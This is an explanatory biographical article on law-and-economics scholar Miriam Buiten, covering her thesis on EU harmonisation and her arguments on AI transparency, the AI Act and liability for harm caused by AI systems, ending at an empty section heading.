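# Miriam C. Buiten: career and research in law and economics

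## Who is Miriam Buiten, and how did she come to combine law with economics?

Miriam C. Buiten is a Dutch scholar of law and economics who has been a full professor at the University of St. Gallen, in Switzerland, since 1 February 2025. The university's *Appointment* (2025) lists her fields as technology law, liability law and antitrust law (the law against cartels and abuses of market power). She works mainly on the regulation of artificial intelligence, including who should pay when it causes harm, and on the responsibilities of online platforms such as YouTube and Amazon. She is also vice director of the university's Institute for Law and Economics, a research fellow at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, and a board member of the German Law and Economics Association.

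### Law and economics

Law and economics is the study of legal rules through the incentives they create and their costs and benefits to society. A lawyer settling a dispute asks what a rule means and whether it covers the case, while a scholar of law and economics asks, before anyone is harmed, how people will behave once they know the rule. On this view, a rule is bad if it leads people to take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent, even if it fits well with the rest of the legal code. Much of the field treats law as a way to correct market failures, where free exchange goes wrong, for instance because a factory's smoke harms neighbours who never agreed to it.

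Accidents are the standard example, and are important to Buiten's later work on AI. Under negligence, or fault-based liability, someone pays for harm only if they failed to take the required care, while under strict liability they pay regardless of fault. Suppose a delivery company can fit a van with a braking sensor for €100, and the sensor prevents accidents that would cost pedestrians €300 on average. Under both rules, the company has a reason to buy it. A court applying negligence would find the company careless for not fitting the sensor, and under strict liability the company would have to pay the €300 itself.

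Negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the losses from accidents that happen even with the sensor in place. Under negligence, the injured pedestrian bears them, because the company did all that the law required. Strict liability shifts them to the company, which then has a reason to consider how many vans it runs as well as how safely it runs them. But strict liability makes useful activities more expensive, and it can weaken pedestrians' reasons to be careful unless courts reduce compensation for careless victims. The better rule therefore depends on who can do most to reduce the harm.

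### Training in two subjects

Buiten calls herself "a lawyer and an economist by training" on the University of St.Gallen's *Welcome to Law & Tech Lab* page. Between 2007 and 2011, she took two bachelor's degrees at Erasmus University Rotterdam, one in economics and one in Dutch law. She therefore studied the two subjects together from the start, whereas many legal scholars learn economics later.

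She completed the European Master in Law and Economics, a joint programme that took her to Hamburg and Bologna, with distinction in 2012 and immediately began doctoral research. The CV on *Miriam Buiten*, her page at the St. Gallen institute ILE-HSG, lists research visits to Bologna in 2012–13 and Hamburg in 2013. It also shows that, alongside her doctoral research, she studied in Rotterdam from 2013 to 2015 for another master's degree, an LL.M. in international and European public law, and worked as a jurist at the law firm Stibbe in Amsterdam in 2014–2015.

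In 2016–2017 she was a trainee in the European Commission department that enforces competition law. She served on a task force for the Digital Single Market, the Commission's programme for bringing down national barriers to online trade and services. This is the first post on her CV with a clear link to digital markets. The thesis she was finishing dealt with consumer contracts and cartels.

The same CV dates her doctorate to 2012–2016, but Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Miriam Buiten* (2017) announced her public defence for 8 June 2017, and the Hamburg library record of her thesis gives the same date for the oral examination. The CV's dates probably cover her years in the doctoral programme, which would put the Commission traineeship between the end of the programme and the defence. According to Competition Policy International's *Miriam Buiten*, she took the degree within an Erasmus Mundus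 joint doctorate, a type of programme that several European universities run together. Her supervisors were Neil Rickman and Roger Van den Bergh.

### The thesis: when should Europe have one rule?

In *Harmonisation and the EU Internal Market*, Buiten (2017) asked when the European Union should replace differing national rules with common ones, a process known as harmonisation. Her two cases came from private law, which governs dealings between citizens and companies. They were consumer contract law and antitrust damages actions, in which people who overpaid because of a cartel sue its members for compensation.

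She starts from the economic theory of federalism, which addresses what level of government should make a rule. The theory tends to favour local rules, because people in different places want different things and a central rule cannot match all of them. Separate jurisdictions can also try different solutions and copy the ones that work. Centralising a policy gives up some of both advantages, so it needs a particular benefit to make up for the loss.

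The idea goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that people can choose among communities and settle in the one whose policies suit them best. As Buiten (2016), in *Piecemeal Harmonization of European Civil Law*, points out, Tiebout's argument assumes that people know what other jurisdictions offer and can move at little cost. Where those assumptions fail, the case for a common rule may grow stronger. She goes through four reasons that can justify one:

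- One jurisdiction's rule may push costs onto its neighbours.
- Governments may compete to attract business by relaxing their standards, until all of them end up lower than any of them wanted.
- A single legislator may be able to design and run a policy more cheaply than many.
- Common rules may cut transaction costs, here the expense of finding out about foreign law or drafting a separate contract for each country.

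The thesis makes its most pointed argument about the last of these, which matters most in EU law. The EU's power to legislate for its internal market rests on the idea of market integration, which means removing obstacles to trade between member states. Buiten found that this idea sets hardly any limit to harmonisation, because almost any difference between national laws can count as an obstacle. Legislators who consider only the obstacles can therefore always find another to remove. For example, a Dutch shop that sells to Italians incurs costs in dealing with Italian consumer law. Differences in deadlines, forms, court procedures and guarantees also add costs.

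Buiten built differing preferences into a model of trade to account for a loss that the integration argument leaves out. Common rules lower transaction costs, so more firms sell across borders and competition improves. But a common rule also suits some populations less well than their old one did. Suppose shoppers in one country want a long period for returning goods and accept higher prices for it, while shoppers in another prefer low prices and a short period. Any single period will disappoint at least one group. Harmonisation is worth having only if the gain from competition exceeds the loss from the worse fit.

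She therefore argued that subsidiarity, the EU principle that the Union should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves, should work as an efficiency principle. The institutions would weigh all the economic arguments for and against a common rule, with a benefit to the internal market as one consideration among several.

The argument is strong against treating every legal difference as a trade barrier, but it is less helpful in deciding a particular case. A model can show that the trade-off exists, but someone still has to estimate how much Italians and Dutch people mind losing their own rules, and these preferences have no market price. Buiten herself reported in the 2016 chapter that some legal scholars see court procedure as part of a nation's culture, or as the expression of a political choice, and hold that values other than efficiency are central to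 it. A reader who takes that view will reject a cost-benefit test for subsidiarity on principle, however complete it is.

### A worked case: the deadline for suing a cartel

In 2014 the EU adopted a directive on antitrust damages actions to secure full compensation for victims and end the wide differences between member states' rules. The directive also covers limitation periods, the deadlines after which victims can no longer sue. Buiten wrote the 2016 chapter on these deadlines while she was a doctoral candidate, and its general part applies the economic tests to the law of court procedure.

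Most of the reasons for a common rule are weak there. A lawsuit takes place between the parties, so a country's procedural rules impose few costs on its neighbours. A race to lower standards is also a minor worry, since claimants bring work to a country's law firms but burden its courts, and it is unclear that the country gains by attracting them. Economies of scale are doubtful when every member state already has a working set of rules. Lower transaction costs are a real benefit, but only to the extent that the rules become uniform, and differences in language, interpretation and the underlying law will remain. Several of these arguments follow Louis Visscher, a law and economics scholar who also doubted that a "level playing field" is worth pursuing, since different groups may prefer different rules. He added that wages and infrastructure would differ between countries even under a common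 law.

Lawyers have a better argument for harmonising national procedure, which Buiten also considered. EU law grants people rights, but national courts enforce them. If one country's deadline runs out sooner than another's, one victim of a cartel may lose the chance to sue while another victim of the same cartel, with the same right, can still do so. Since the EU was already shaping national procedure through legislation and court rulings, she thought it might be more useful to ask how to harmonise than whether to.

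Each available method of harmonising procedural law has drawbacks. Harmonising all of it would keep each legal system coherent, but this is politically unlikely and makes little sense where the underlying law still differs. Common rules for cross-border disputes alone leave national courts applying two standards. The EU can also legislate field by field, as it did with the damages directive. Critics say this breaks up national procedure, because a cartel victim then sues under different rules from other claimants in the same court.

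The directive requires a limitation period of at least five years, so one country may allow five years and another ten, and a victim in the second can still sue when a victim in the first no longer can. Buiten pointed out that rules may also keep diverging because governments implement the directive differently, some of its terms are unclear, and it leaves other national rules on deadlines untouched. In the thesis she concluded that this limited scope may keep the directive from creating the intended level playing field. This weakens the case for harmonisation based on lower transaction costs, because member states give up part of their own procedural order while businesses and victims must still find out what the law is in each country.

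### When compensation works against detection

The directive also illustrates a problem that uniform rules would not solve. Damages claims can make cartel members less willing to confess, and competition authorities discover many cartels through leniency programmes, which offer a reduced penalty to a member that confesses and hands over evidence.

In a hypothetical case, a cartel member faces a fine of €100 million if the authority uncovers the cartel, which has a 30 per cent chance of happening. If victims never sue, staying silent costs the firm €30 million on average, while confessing costs nothing because it brings full immunity from the fine, so the firm confesses. If victims can sue easily and will win €60 million from the firm whenever the cartel comes to light, staying silent costs an average of €48 million, which is 30 per cent of €160 million. Confessing costs the full €60 million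 because it exposes the cartel. The firm therefore stays silent, the authority loses its witness, and the victims may never learn that they had a claim.

If the law caps the confessing firm's damages at €20 million, confessing becomes the cheaper choice again. Buiten similarly argued in the thesis that some liability rules may need adjusting so that damages claims do not undermine leniency. But the confessing firm then escapes part of the bill, and either its cartel partners or their victims must bear the difference.

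She returned to the problem with van Wijck and Winters in *Does the European Damages Directive Make Consumers Better Off?* (2018). The paper started from earlier research suggesting that easier private claims tend to make leniency programmes less effective. Other economists argue that damages actions do not make leniency less attractive. In the figures above, the effect depends on the chance of detection and on how much confessing adds to the firm's exposure. If the authority were 70 per cent likely to find the cartel anyway, silence would cost €112 million and the firm would confess even without a cap.

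This is typical law and economics reasoning, in which a rule that clearly helps the victims of a known cartel may also mean that fewer cartels are discovered. While writing the thesis, Buiten also developed a habit of treating the choice of a rule, its scope and its enforcement as one problem. She argued there that harmonisation has effects through all three, in addition to any saving in transaction costs.

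### From Mannheim to St. Gallen

Buiten became junior professor of law and economics at the University of Mannheim, in Germany, in June 2017, the same month she defended her thesis. A junior professorship is a fixed-term German post, usually lasting up to six years, that allows researchers who have recently finished a doctorate to teach and lead research independently. Germany introduced it in 2002 as an alternative to the older path to a chair, in which scholars normally worked under a senior professor until they completed a habilitation.

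In Mannheim she joined a research centre, funded by the German Research Foundation, where economists studied market regulation, equality of opportunity and financial stability. She was a visiting professor at McGill University in Montreal in 2018 and at the University of Adelaide in 2019. Her subject was changing in these years. CERRE published her report on the liability of hosting platforms in 2018, and her article on the transparency of AI followed in 2019. Before moving to Switzerland, she also worked on policy studies for the European Commission and the Dutch government. CERRE's *Miriam Buiten* says these studies covered online intermediaries in e-commerce and ways to reduce regulatory burdens.

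She left Mannheim in January 2020 and started at St. Gallen in February as an assistant professor with tenure track, a post that can lead to a permanent chair if the university is satisfied with the holder's work. From 2020 to 2022 she led a research team on "Platform Governance", funded by the university's Basic Research Fund. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Annual Report 2022*, the team studied what responsibility platforms bear for illegal content that users post, and what they owe to the people it affects. The project contributed to a book on platform liability, forthcoming with Oxford University Press. At the start of 2023 she and five other law professors founded the Law & Tech Lab, a group working on AI, robotics and platforms.

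In the same report, she said that legal research should be socially relevant and that academics have an important task in contributing to legislation. In line with this view, she has written policy reports alongside her journal articles since her Mannheim years.

In 2024 Buiten won the Latsis Prize, which the Fondation Latsis Internationale gives each year to young researchers at selected Swiss universities. Sources date the award differently because there were two ceremonies. St. Gallen presented the prize at its annual celebration in May, as the University of St.Gallen's *Dies academicus 2024* (2024) reports. Fondation Latsis' *Latsis University Prizes* records the foundation's own ceremony in Geneva on 17 October, where Buiten appeared with the winners from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the University of Geneva. The foundation cited her work on regulating new technologies and AI and her contribution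 at the intersection of law and economics. She had already won a research award from the German Law and Economics Association, according to the University of Geneva's profile, *Miriam Buiten*.

Buiten completed her habilitation in November 2024, at Mannheim rather than St. Gallen. A habilitation is a qualification above the doctorate, traditional for professorships in German-speaking countries. The candidate submits a second major work, either a book or a body of articles, and a faculty examines it before granting the right to teach the subject independently. Buiten became a full professor at St. Gallen within three months. Anne van Aaken, who held an earlier law and economics post there, took the same steps. According to the Max Schmidheiny Foundation, which paid for that post, van Aaken held it on tenure track from 2006 and became a full professor in 2012 after her habilitation.

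Buiten gave her inaugural lecture, "If Law Shapes the Digital World, Who Shapes the Law?", on 3 March 2026 and was a visiting scholar at Columbia Law School in New York from April to June. Her teaching for autumn 2026 still draws on her training in both law and economics, with one course on the methods of law and economics and another on governing digital platforms.

Her newest role is at St. Gallen's Center for Law & Tech, which she co-founded and which began work in September 2026. The center is meant to support research, teaching and continuing education on law and technology, and to bring academics and practitioners together. Its official launch is set for 11 December 2026. According to the programme on the University of St.Gallen's *Professor Buiten* page, she will discuss protecting children online with Isabelle Wildhaber, a St. Gallen professor of private and commercial law, in a session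 called "Born to doomscroll". Other sessions will cover deepfakes and the use of AI in public administration.

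## What did she argue about regulating AI and making it transparent?

By the late 2010s, several public bodies wanted AI systems to provide explanations for their decisions. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that nobody should use AI with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could generate a full explanation for its decisions, and the European Parliament had asked for something similar. In *Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from her Mannheim years, Buiten (2019) asked what such a demand would mean in practice. She argued that lawmakers should examine the algorithms behind the label "AI" and find out where they go wrong. Lawmakers should then ask whether producers can supply an explanation, whether anyone can use it, and whether it is worth the cost.

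### Why "AI" makes a poor legal target

A law on AI has to define AI so that companies can tell whether they must comply. Buiten found no satisfactory definition. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term, defined AI as the science of making intelligent machines, which leaves open what "intelligent" means. Under other definitions, a system counts as AI if it does something that would require intelligence in a human. But people tend to revise that judgement once a machine succeeds. Buiten put it bluntly, writing that "AI is what we call AI". Chess programs, for example, once counted as AI, but chess now looks like a fairly easy problem for a computer.

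Definitions of AI based on autonomy, the ability to act without human control, have the same weakness. Buiten gave the example of cars. Most people would say that an ordinary car is not autonomous, and many would say that a self-driving car is. A car that only keeps its distance from the vehicle in front automatically is harder to classify. If the law required AI to be transparent, it would be unclear whether the maker of such a car had to comply and what it would have to explain.

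One of her examples shows how easily a system can be mislabelled. The article describes a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 as an accident in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian, but the crash killed the driver, who was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that still required supervision.

She also drew on an older dispute about internet law. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a US judge, compared "cyberlaw" to a "law of the horse". He argued that a scholar could collect every case about horse sales, kicks from horses and veterinary care, but would understand them better as part of contract law or tort law (the law on compensation for wrongs). Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied that cyberspace had distinctive features and identifying them was the key to regulating it.

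Buiten argued that lawyers should check whether existing law already solves a problem that only looks new. She also thought they should learn how algorithms change decision-making, because a court cannot decide what care a producer should have taken without some idea of why the system behaved unpredictably. She did not think this necessarily required new laws written around the technology.

Focusing on algorithms works as advice on what to study, but it does not settle what a law should cover. An algorithm is any set of instructions for a computer, so the term is even broader than "AI". She later suggested that transparency duties should depend on the risks of a decision, which is more useful for setting a law's scope because a law can specify the decisions it covers.

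In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) counted her among the scholars who think a single legal definition of AI is not feasible, and developed the case further. He checked existing definitions against six requirements for legal definitions and found them vague and far too broad. His analysis weakens hers on one point, because he argued that a specific written definition does not become inflexible just because the popular idea of AI may shift whenever a machine succeeds. This argument is less convincing for definitions that rely on "intelligence" or "autonomy", since a court must still decide what those words mean. Schuett proposed defining a law's scope by what a system is used for, how it is built and what it can do. One of his examples was law-enforcement facial recognition that relies on supervised learning.

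### Where algorithms go wrong

Buiten based her account of errors on supervised learning, in which developers give a program many examples with the answers attached, such as old job applications marked "hired" or "rejected". The program finds patterns that link the applications to the answers, and these patterns form its decision model. Developers test the model on further cases before using it on new applicants. Buiten looked for errors in the data, the testing and the decision model.

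Data can mislead because the sample is unrepresentative or because the data accurately reflects an unfair society. If police arrest one group more often, a program that predicts reoffending may repeat the pattern. More data does not solve this. Google Flu Trends had a lot of data but still massively overestimated the spread of flu, partly because it overlooked information, such as flu's seasonality, that ordinary statistical methods could have extracted.

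Testing should catch such errors, but only if the test cases resemble the people the system will be used on. Buiten cited a program that beat dermatologists at spotting skin cancer in photographs. It had learned mostly from pictures of white skin, so it might do worse on darker skin. A test on more pictures of white skin would not reveal the problem.

A complex decision model makes both kinds of error harder to find. It may also react badly to its surroundings, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016 (the article says 2017). Tay learned from its conversations, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because Twitter users had flooded it with racist messages. Tay's failure could equally count as a data problem, and Buiten accepted that a failure can't always be traced to one stage.

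### One rejected applicant and three kinds of transparency

One of Buiten's examples was hiring, and she cited a Reuters report that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool biased against women. In a simplified case, a firm trains a program on ten years of hiring records from a period when its managers preferred men. To avoid bias, the firm first deletes each applicant's sex. The records still show career breaks, which 30 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men have taken. Because the firm seldom hired people with breaks, the program deducts 10 points from their scores. Women therefore still lose 3 points on average, compared with half a point for men.

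The career break is a proxy, a neutral-looking detail that stands in for a sensitive one. Buiten's own example was a home address that reveals ethnicity. She warned that it may be impossible to find and remove every proxy in advance if the dataset is large enough.

Buiten distinguished transparency about a system's input, its decision process and its outcomes. For example, a firm might reject a woman with a career break because she scored 58 and the pass mark is 65. She would learn something different from each kind of transparency.

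If the input is transparent, the applicant can see the data used to train, test and run the program. She learns that it included her career break but not her sex. A court can see that the firm used to hire mostly men. But neither can tell from the data whether the break counted against her. As Buiten pointed out, data that could reveal a sensitive trait does not always lead to discrimination.

**Decision process.** The applicant learns about the 10-point deduction, without which she would have scored 68 and passed. A court can then ask the firm to justify the deduction. This kind of transparency is the most informative and the hardest to provide. In a neural network, the effect of a career break may depend on hundreds of other details, so there may be no single deduction to report. Disclosing the source code would not help much, because most people cannot read it and a system that keeps learning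 soon changes.

Suppose 600 men and 400 women applied, and the hiring program shortlisted 120 men and 40 women, or 20 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women. An applicant could not learn from these figures why she was rejected, but they may be enough to start a court case. Buiten noted that in some US employment cases, statistics like these can shift the burden of proof to the employer. She thought using outcome statistics this way could be considerably more workable than requiring details of how a sensitive trait affected one decision.

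An expert can also test the program by resubmitting the application with one detail changed. Changing the applicant's sex would not change her score, because the program does not receive that information, and a careless expert might conclude that the program treats women fairly. But removing her career break would raise the score to 68. The expert needs the input data to know what to change and access to the program to run the test. Buiten suggested combining the two for people who believe a system has harmed them.

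### When is an explanation worth its cost?

Buiten argued that an explanation must be feasible for the producer to give and useful to the recipient. Producers can usually be transparent about inputs and outcomes more easily than about the decision process, but that is not always what the recipient needs. A court deciding whether a producer was negligent, for example, may already know that the outcome was harmful. It needs to know what went wrong inside the system, in terms a judge can follow. The producer has to plan for this from the start, because an algorithm, unlike a human witness, cannot refine its explanation later without more training data.

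She listed several costs to set against these benefits:

- Engineers spend time on explanations that they could spend on other goals.
- Models that are simple enough to explain may be less accurate, and inaccuracy also harms people.
- Disclosure may reveal trade secrets.
- The expense may fall disproportionately on small companies and discourage innovation.

She thought these costs could be justified for decisions that greatly affect other people, such as those on loans, jobs or parole. For less important decisions, such as what Netflix recommends, statistics on overall performance might be enough. If a useful explanation is not feasible, she wrote, it may be necessary to ask whether the risk justifies limiting the algorithm's use, so producers cannot count on complexity as an excuse.

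It is disputed whether transparency makes AI less accurate. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) cites studies in which some opaque systems were much more accurate than transparent ones. He also reports that some data scientists want regulators to allow only interpretable models in medical devices. If an interpretable model is just as accurate for a given task, Buiten's balance shifts towards transparency because no accuracy is lost.

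Her test also depends on who receives the explanation. She worried that judges and injured people would remain at a disadvantage against the experts who build algorithms, but a regulator can hire its own experts. It may therefore find technical information very useful even when a rejected applicant cannot use it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office can order companies to provide access to the systems it supervises and explain them, and it can appoint outside specialists to help.

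### What the AI Act did instead

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does define AI. Under Article 3, an AI system is machine-based, has some autonomy, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. It may or may not adapt after release. This definition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

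The definition avoids the word "intelligence" and sets no minimum level of autonomy, so it should shift less over time than the ones Buiten criticised. That also makes it broad, and Ebers, whose paper had support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, argues that it covers almost all software. The main exception is for systems that only follow rules written by people. The Act would therefore not apply to the applicant's case if the firm's programmers had written a rule to reject everyone with a career break, but it could apply if a program had learned the same rule from data.

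Buiten's prediction of uncertainty about scope has partly come true, since the European Commission had to issue guidelines to help companies work out whether their software counts as AI. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, they are not binding and will evolve with experience.

But the definition matters less than she expected, because the heaviest duties depend on what a system is used for. Annex III of the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, while most of the Act does not apply to self-driving cars. In a revised version of his paper, Schuett had already called the definition in the Commission's 2021 proposal an "empty shell" and located the substance in the proposal's lists of techniques and uses. The final Act dropped the list of techniques from the definition but kept the list of uses. Basing duties on use is close to the risk-based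 approach Buiten recommended for transparency.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

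Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, as it is not among the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the 2026 regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for hiring, to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. An applicant rejected in December 2026 may therefore have a right that is hard to use, because the employer could argue that the rules classifying its program as high-risk do not apply yet, or that the program is exempt.

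The applicant may also have a right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind decisions based solely on automated processing. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may add little in practice to this older right. Article 86 could still matter where a recruiter makes the final choice from a computer's ranking, because that decision is not solely automated.

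Article 86 does well on the usefulness of explanations but leaves open Buiten's question of whether they are feasible. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The rejected applicant would therefore need to be told about the career break, as well as that a computer ranked her. But she must ask the employer, which may have bought the program and know little about how it works. The Act will require producers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for employers to interpret the results, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027.

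### Hiring with a general-purpose model

Buiten's account of supervised learning still fits many programs that score loan or job applications, but it fits less well when an employer gives a large language model a stack of CVs and asks for the ten best candidates. Such a model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and its developer then adjusts it with further examples and feedback. The employer may never have trained it on hiring records.

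This changes what each kind of transparency can offer. The training data is too large and general for an applicant to search for the source of a bias. The developer cannot test the model for every job and every way an employer might phrase the request, and a small change in wording may alter the ranking. The decision process is spread across billions of numerical settings. Outcome transparency remains the most useful, because an expert can submit many pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break and count how often the model ranks the one without the break higher.

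Her remark that an algorithm cannot refine its explanation afterwards also needs updating, because anyone can ask a language model why it ranked a candidate low and then ask follow-up questions. But each answer is newly generated text and may not match the process that produced the ranking. Buiten made a similar point about people, who may give socially acceptable reasons for a decision instead of their real ones. If the model's answer cites a lack of experience, but the candidate moves up the list whenever the expert removes the career break from her application, a court should give more weight to the expert's test than to the model's answer.

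## Who does she think should pay when an AI system causes harm?

Buiten thinks an AI system's producer and its operator (the person or firm that owns or uses it) should share responsibility for the harm it causes. Each should pay for the risks it can control most cheaply. She expects much of the burden to shift towards producers when systems are autonomous, but she opposes making them pay for every accident. She also doubts that operators should face strict liability just because they use AI.

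She developed most of this position with Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz. De Streel is a professor of European law at the University of Namur in Belgium and directs CERRE's digital research programme. Peitz is a professor of economics at the University of Mannheim, where Buiten used to work, and studies digital markets and competition. The three had already written together about online platforms. In *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence*, a CERRE report, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2021) asked whether existing rules cover the risks of AI and how people would behave under different rules.

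*The law and economics of AI liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2023), a journal article that grew out of the report, disclosed that the report had received "support and/or input" from Google, Vodafone, the consumer organisation BEUC and three departments of the European Commission. The report specifies that Google and Vodafone supported the project as CERRE members, while BEUC and the Commission took part in discussions, and that the sponsors bear no responsibility for the contents. Google had an obvious interest in the outcome. The report's caution about strict liability suits a company that sells AI, but its proposals to treat software as a product and make defects easier to prove do not.

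### How a victim can end up with nobody to sue

Suppose a hospital uses a program to look for tumours in scans, and the program misses one. Under fault-based liability, the patient has to prove that someone was at fault, that she suffered damage and that the fault caused it. The doctor can reply that the program finds more tumours than doctors do, so it was reasonable to rely on it. The producer can reply that the program worked as designed and that no program finds every tumour. In *Towards a Liability Framework for AI in Europe* (2022), Buiten and her research assistant Jennifer Pullen warned that the injured person may then have to bear the loss.

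Buiten and her co-authors trace this gap to unpredictability and autonomy. It is hard to call anyone careless for an error nobody could foresee, or to trace harm to a human decision when the system makes its own. They distinguish autonomy from automation. A washing machine runs by itself, but it follows a fixed program, so its maker can be held responsible for what it does.

Partly autonomous systems may be the most awkward. They are safer than a human only if the human supervising them does the job well. Buiten and her co-authors cite the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft in 2018 and 2019. Investigators identified flight software as the immediate cause, and the pilots' manual did not mention the software because Boeing meant it to work in the background.

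Some scholars may overstate how much AI changes. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) calls the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive and makes existing liability law inadequate "technological exceptionalism". This criticism only partly applies to Buiten and her co-authors. They do not think AI is inherently riskier than what it replaces, and they point out that existing law handles the many suppliers involved in cars well.

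### Care, and how much people use AI

*The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (2022), the discussion paper by Buiten, de Streel and Peitz that preceded the journal article, compares the two main rules with a numerical example. A failure would cost other people €1 million. With proper care its probability would be 1 per cent, but the firm has let it rise to 5 per cent. Under strict liability, the firm pays the full €1 million if the failure happens, or €50,000 on average. Under the paper's version of the fault-based rule, the firm pays only for the risk it added, which is four-fifths of the total. It therefore pays €800,000 if the failure happens, or €40,000 on average.

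Under either rule, the firm saves €40,000 by bringing the probability back to 1 per cent, so it has the same reason to be careful. But to apply the fault-based rule, a court has to know both probabilities, and it may have only one failure to judge from. The authors therefore prefer strict liability for rare failures that harm many people at once, such as a large theft of personal data.

A careful firm still owes €10,000 on average under strict liability, but nothing under the fault-based rule. This extra charge discourages overuse of a dangerous activity. It can also discourage an activity that makes others safer, because the firm pays for the accidents but does not collect all the benefits.

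In an illustrative example, a delivery firm's human drivers cause €1,000 of harm per van each year, but the firm pays for only €300 of it because courts find the drivers careless in only some cases. An AI driver would cause €600 of harm, and the firm would be strictly liable for all of it. The firm therefore saves €300 per van by keeping its human drivers, while other people suffer €400 more harm.

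This is why Buiten and Pullen questioned the plan to make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, which the Commission had suggested and the European Parliament supported. Lawmakers usually reserve strict liability for activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care, and AI may reduce the danger. But the argument is weaker than it looks. The firm in the example makes the wrong choice because the law treats its two kinds of driver differently. If it were strictly liable for both, it would choose the AI. Most countries already impose strict liability for driving a car, so in those countries a strict rule for self-driving cars would not favour human drivers.

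Two of their other points are more convincing. Strict liability would not help the patient prove that the program caused her injury, which may be her main difficulty. A strict rule for "high-risk AI" would also lead to disputes over whether a device is AI and whether it is high-risk. Buiten and Pullen suggested that waiting until the problems were clearer might be reasonable, partly because no consumer product yet acted truly autonomously. That reason has weakened since 2022, because companies now sell software agents that carry out tasks with little supervision.

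### The least-cost avoider

When several parties could have prevented an accident, the authors want the law to target the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In another example, an AI system causes expected harm of €1,000 to third parties. The producer can halve that harm by spending €300 on testing, or the user can halve it by spending €600 on monitoring the system.

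| What happens | Cost of precaution | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | €0 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| The producer tests | €300 | €500 | €800 |
| The user monitors | €600 | €500 | €1,100 |
| The user monitors a better design | €100 | €500 | €600 |

With the original design, the producer is the least-cost avoider. A producer that has to pay for the harm will spend €300 on testing to save €500. A user who has to pay will not spend €600 to save €500, so nobody acts unless the user pays the producer to test. Splitting the cost of the harm equally also fails, because testing would then save the producer only €250, less than the €300 it costs. Buiten and colleagues derive the same result in general terms for cases where one party's care can replace the other's.

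If a clearer alarm cuts the cost of monitoring to €100, the user becomes the least-cost avoider. Testing as well would cost €300 and save only €250, half of the remaining €500. But only the producer can install the alarm. If the user bears all the harm, the producer has little reason to improve the design unless buyers notice the alarm and pay more for it. The user, in turn, has no financial reason to respond to the alarm if the producer bears all the harm. Buiten and her co-authors therefore want both to carry some responsibility. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) also link the algorithm's accuracy to the user's effort in their model of shared liability for algorithms that advise people, so a rule aimed at one can change the other.

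Some accidents can be avoided only if everyone takes care. A self-driving car, for example, needs both reliable sensors and working software. The authors suppose that a €1 million accident has a probability of 5 per cent if either supplier is careless and 3 per cent if both are careful, which makes joint care worth €20,000. If care costs the sensor maker €4,000 and the software maker €14,000, both should take it. But if they split the damages equally, each saves only €10,000 by being careful, so the software maker will not take care.

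Buiten and her co-authors propose charging each supplier €400,000 when carelessness causes an accident and the court cannot tell which supplier was careless. Taking care is then worth the full €20,000 to each supplier, and the victim still receives less than the total loss. The authors accept that courts will seldom know the probabilities needed to apply this solution.

### What the trio recommended

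For producers, Buiten and colleagues proposed changes to the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which made producers liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault:

- The law should count software as a product. The old rules covered a program on a DVD, but it was unclear whether they covered the same program as a download.
- It should take account of updates and continued learning. The 1985 directive excused producers from defects that arose after a product reached the market, because they no longer controlled it. A producer that sends out updates still has some control.
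- Courts may need to judge an autonomous system by the failure rate of all the systems running the same algorithm, instead of by one error.
- Victims should face a lower standard of proof, perhaps with a duty on producers to disclose evidence. The authors rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof as too sharp a break with the existing balance.

The boldest of these ideas is to judge an AI system by its failure rate. An autonomous car may drive into a white truck that any attentive person would have seen, and still have far fewer accidents than human drivers. Comparing it with a careful human in that one situation would condemn a system that saves lives. But someone has to choose the acceptable rate, and the authors cite a warning from Gerhard Wagner, a German liability scholar, that courts could end up treating every algorithm except the safest on the market as defective.

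The authors think operators should be responsible for supervising a system, keeping it updated and using it properly. Even when a system needs no supervision, the operator chose to use it and benefits from it. The authors would consider strict liability only in particular sectors or applications, preferably where the EU already has safety rules. Elsewhere they would keep fault-based liability, possibly making fault easier to prove. A presumption that the operator's fault caused the harm might help victims more than strict liability, which usually still requires them to prove what caused the harm.

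They also suggested "autonomy labels", modelled on the EU's energy labels, to tell buyers how much supervision a device needs. A court could use the label to decide whether the operator had been careless. They saw a risk that producers would try to escape liability by making systems less autonomous, even where more autonomy would be safer.

### Defect as the dividing line

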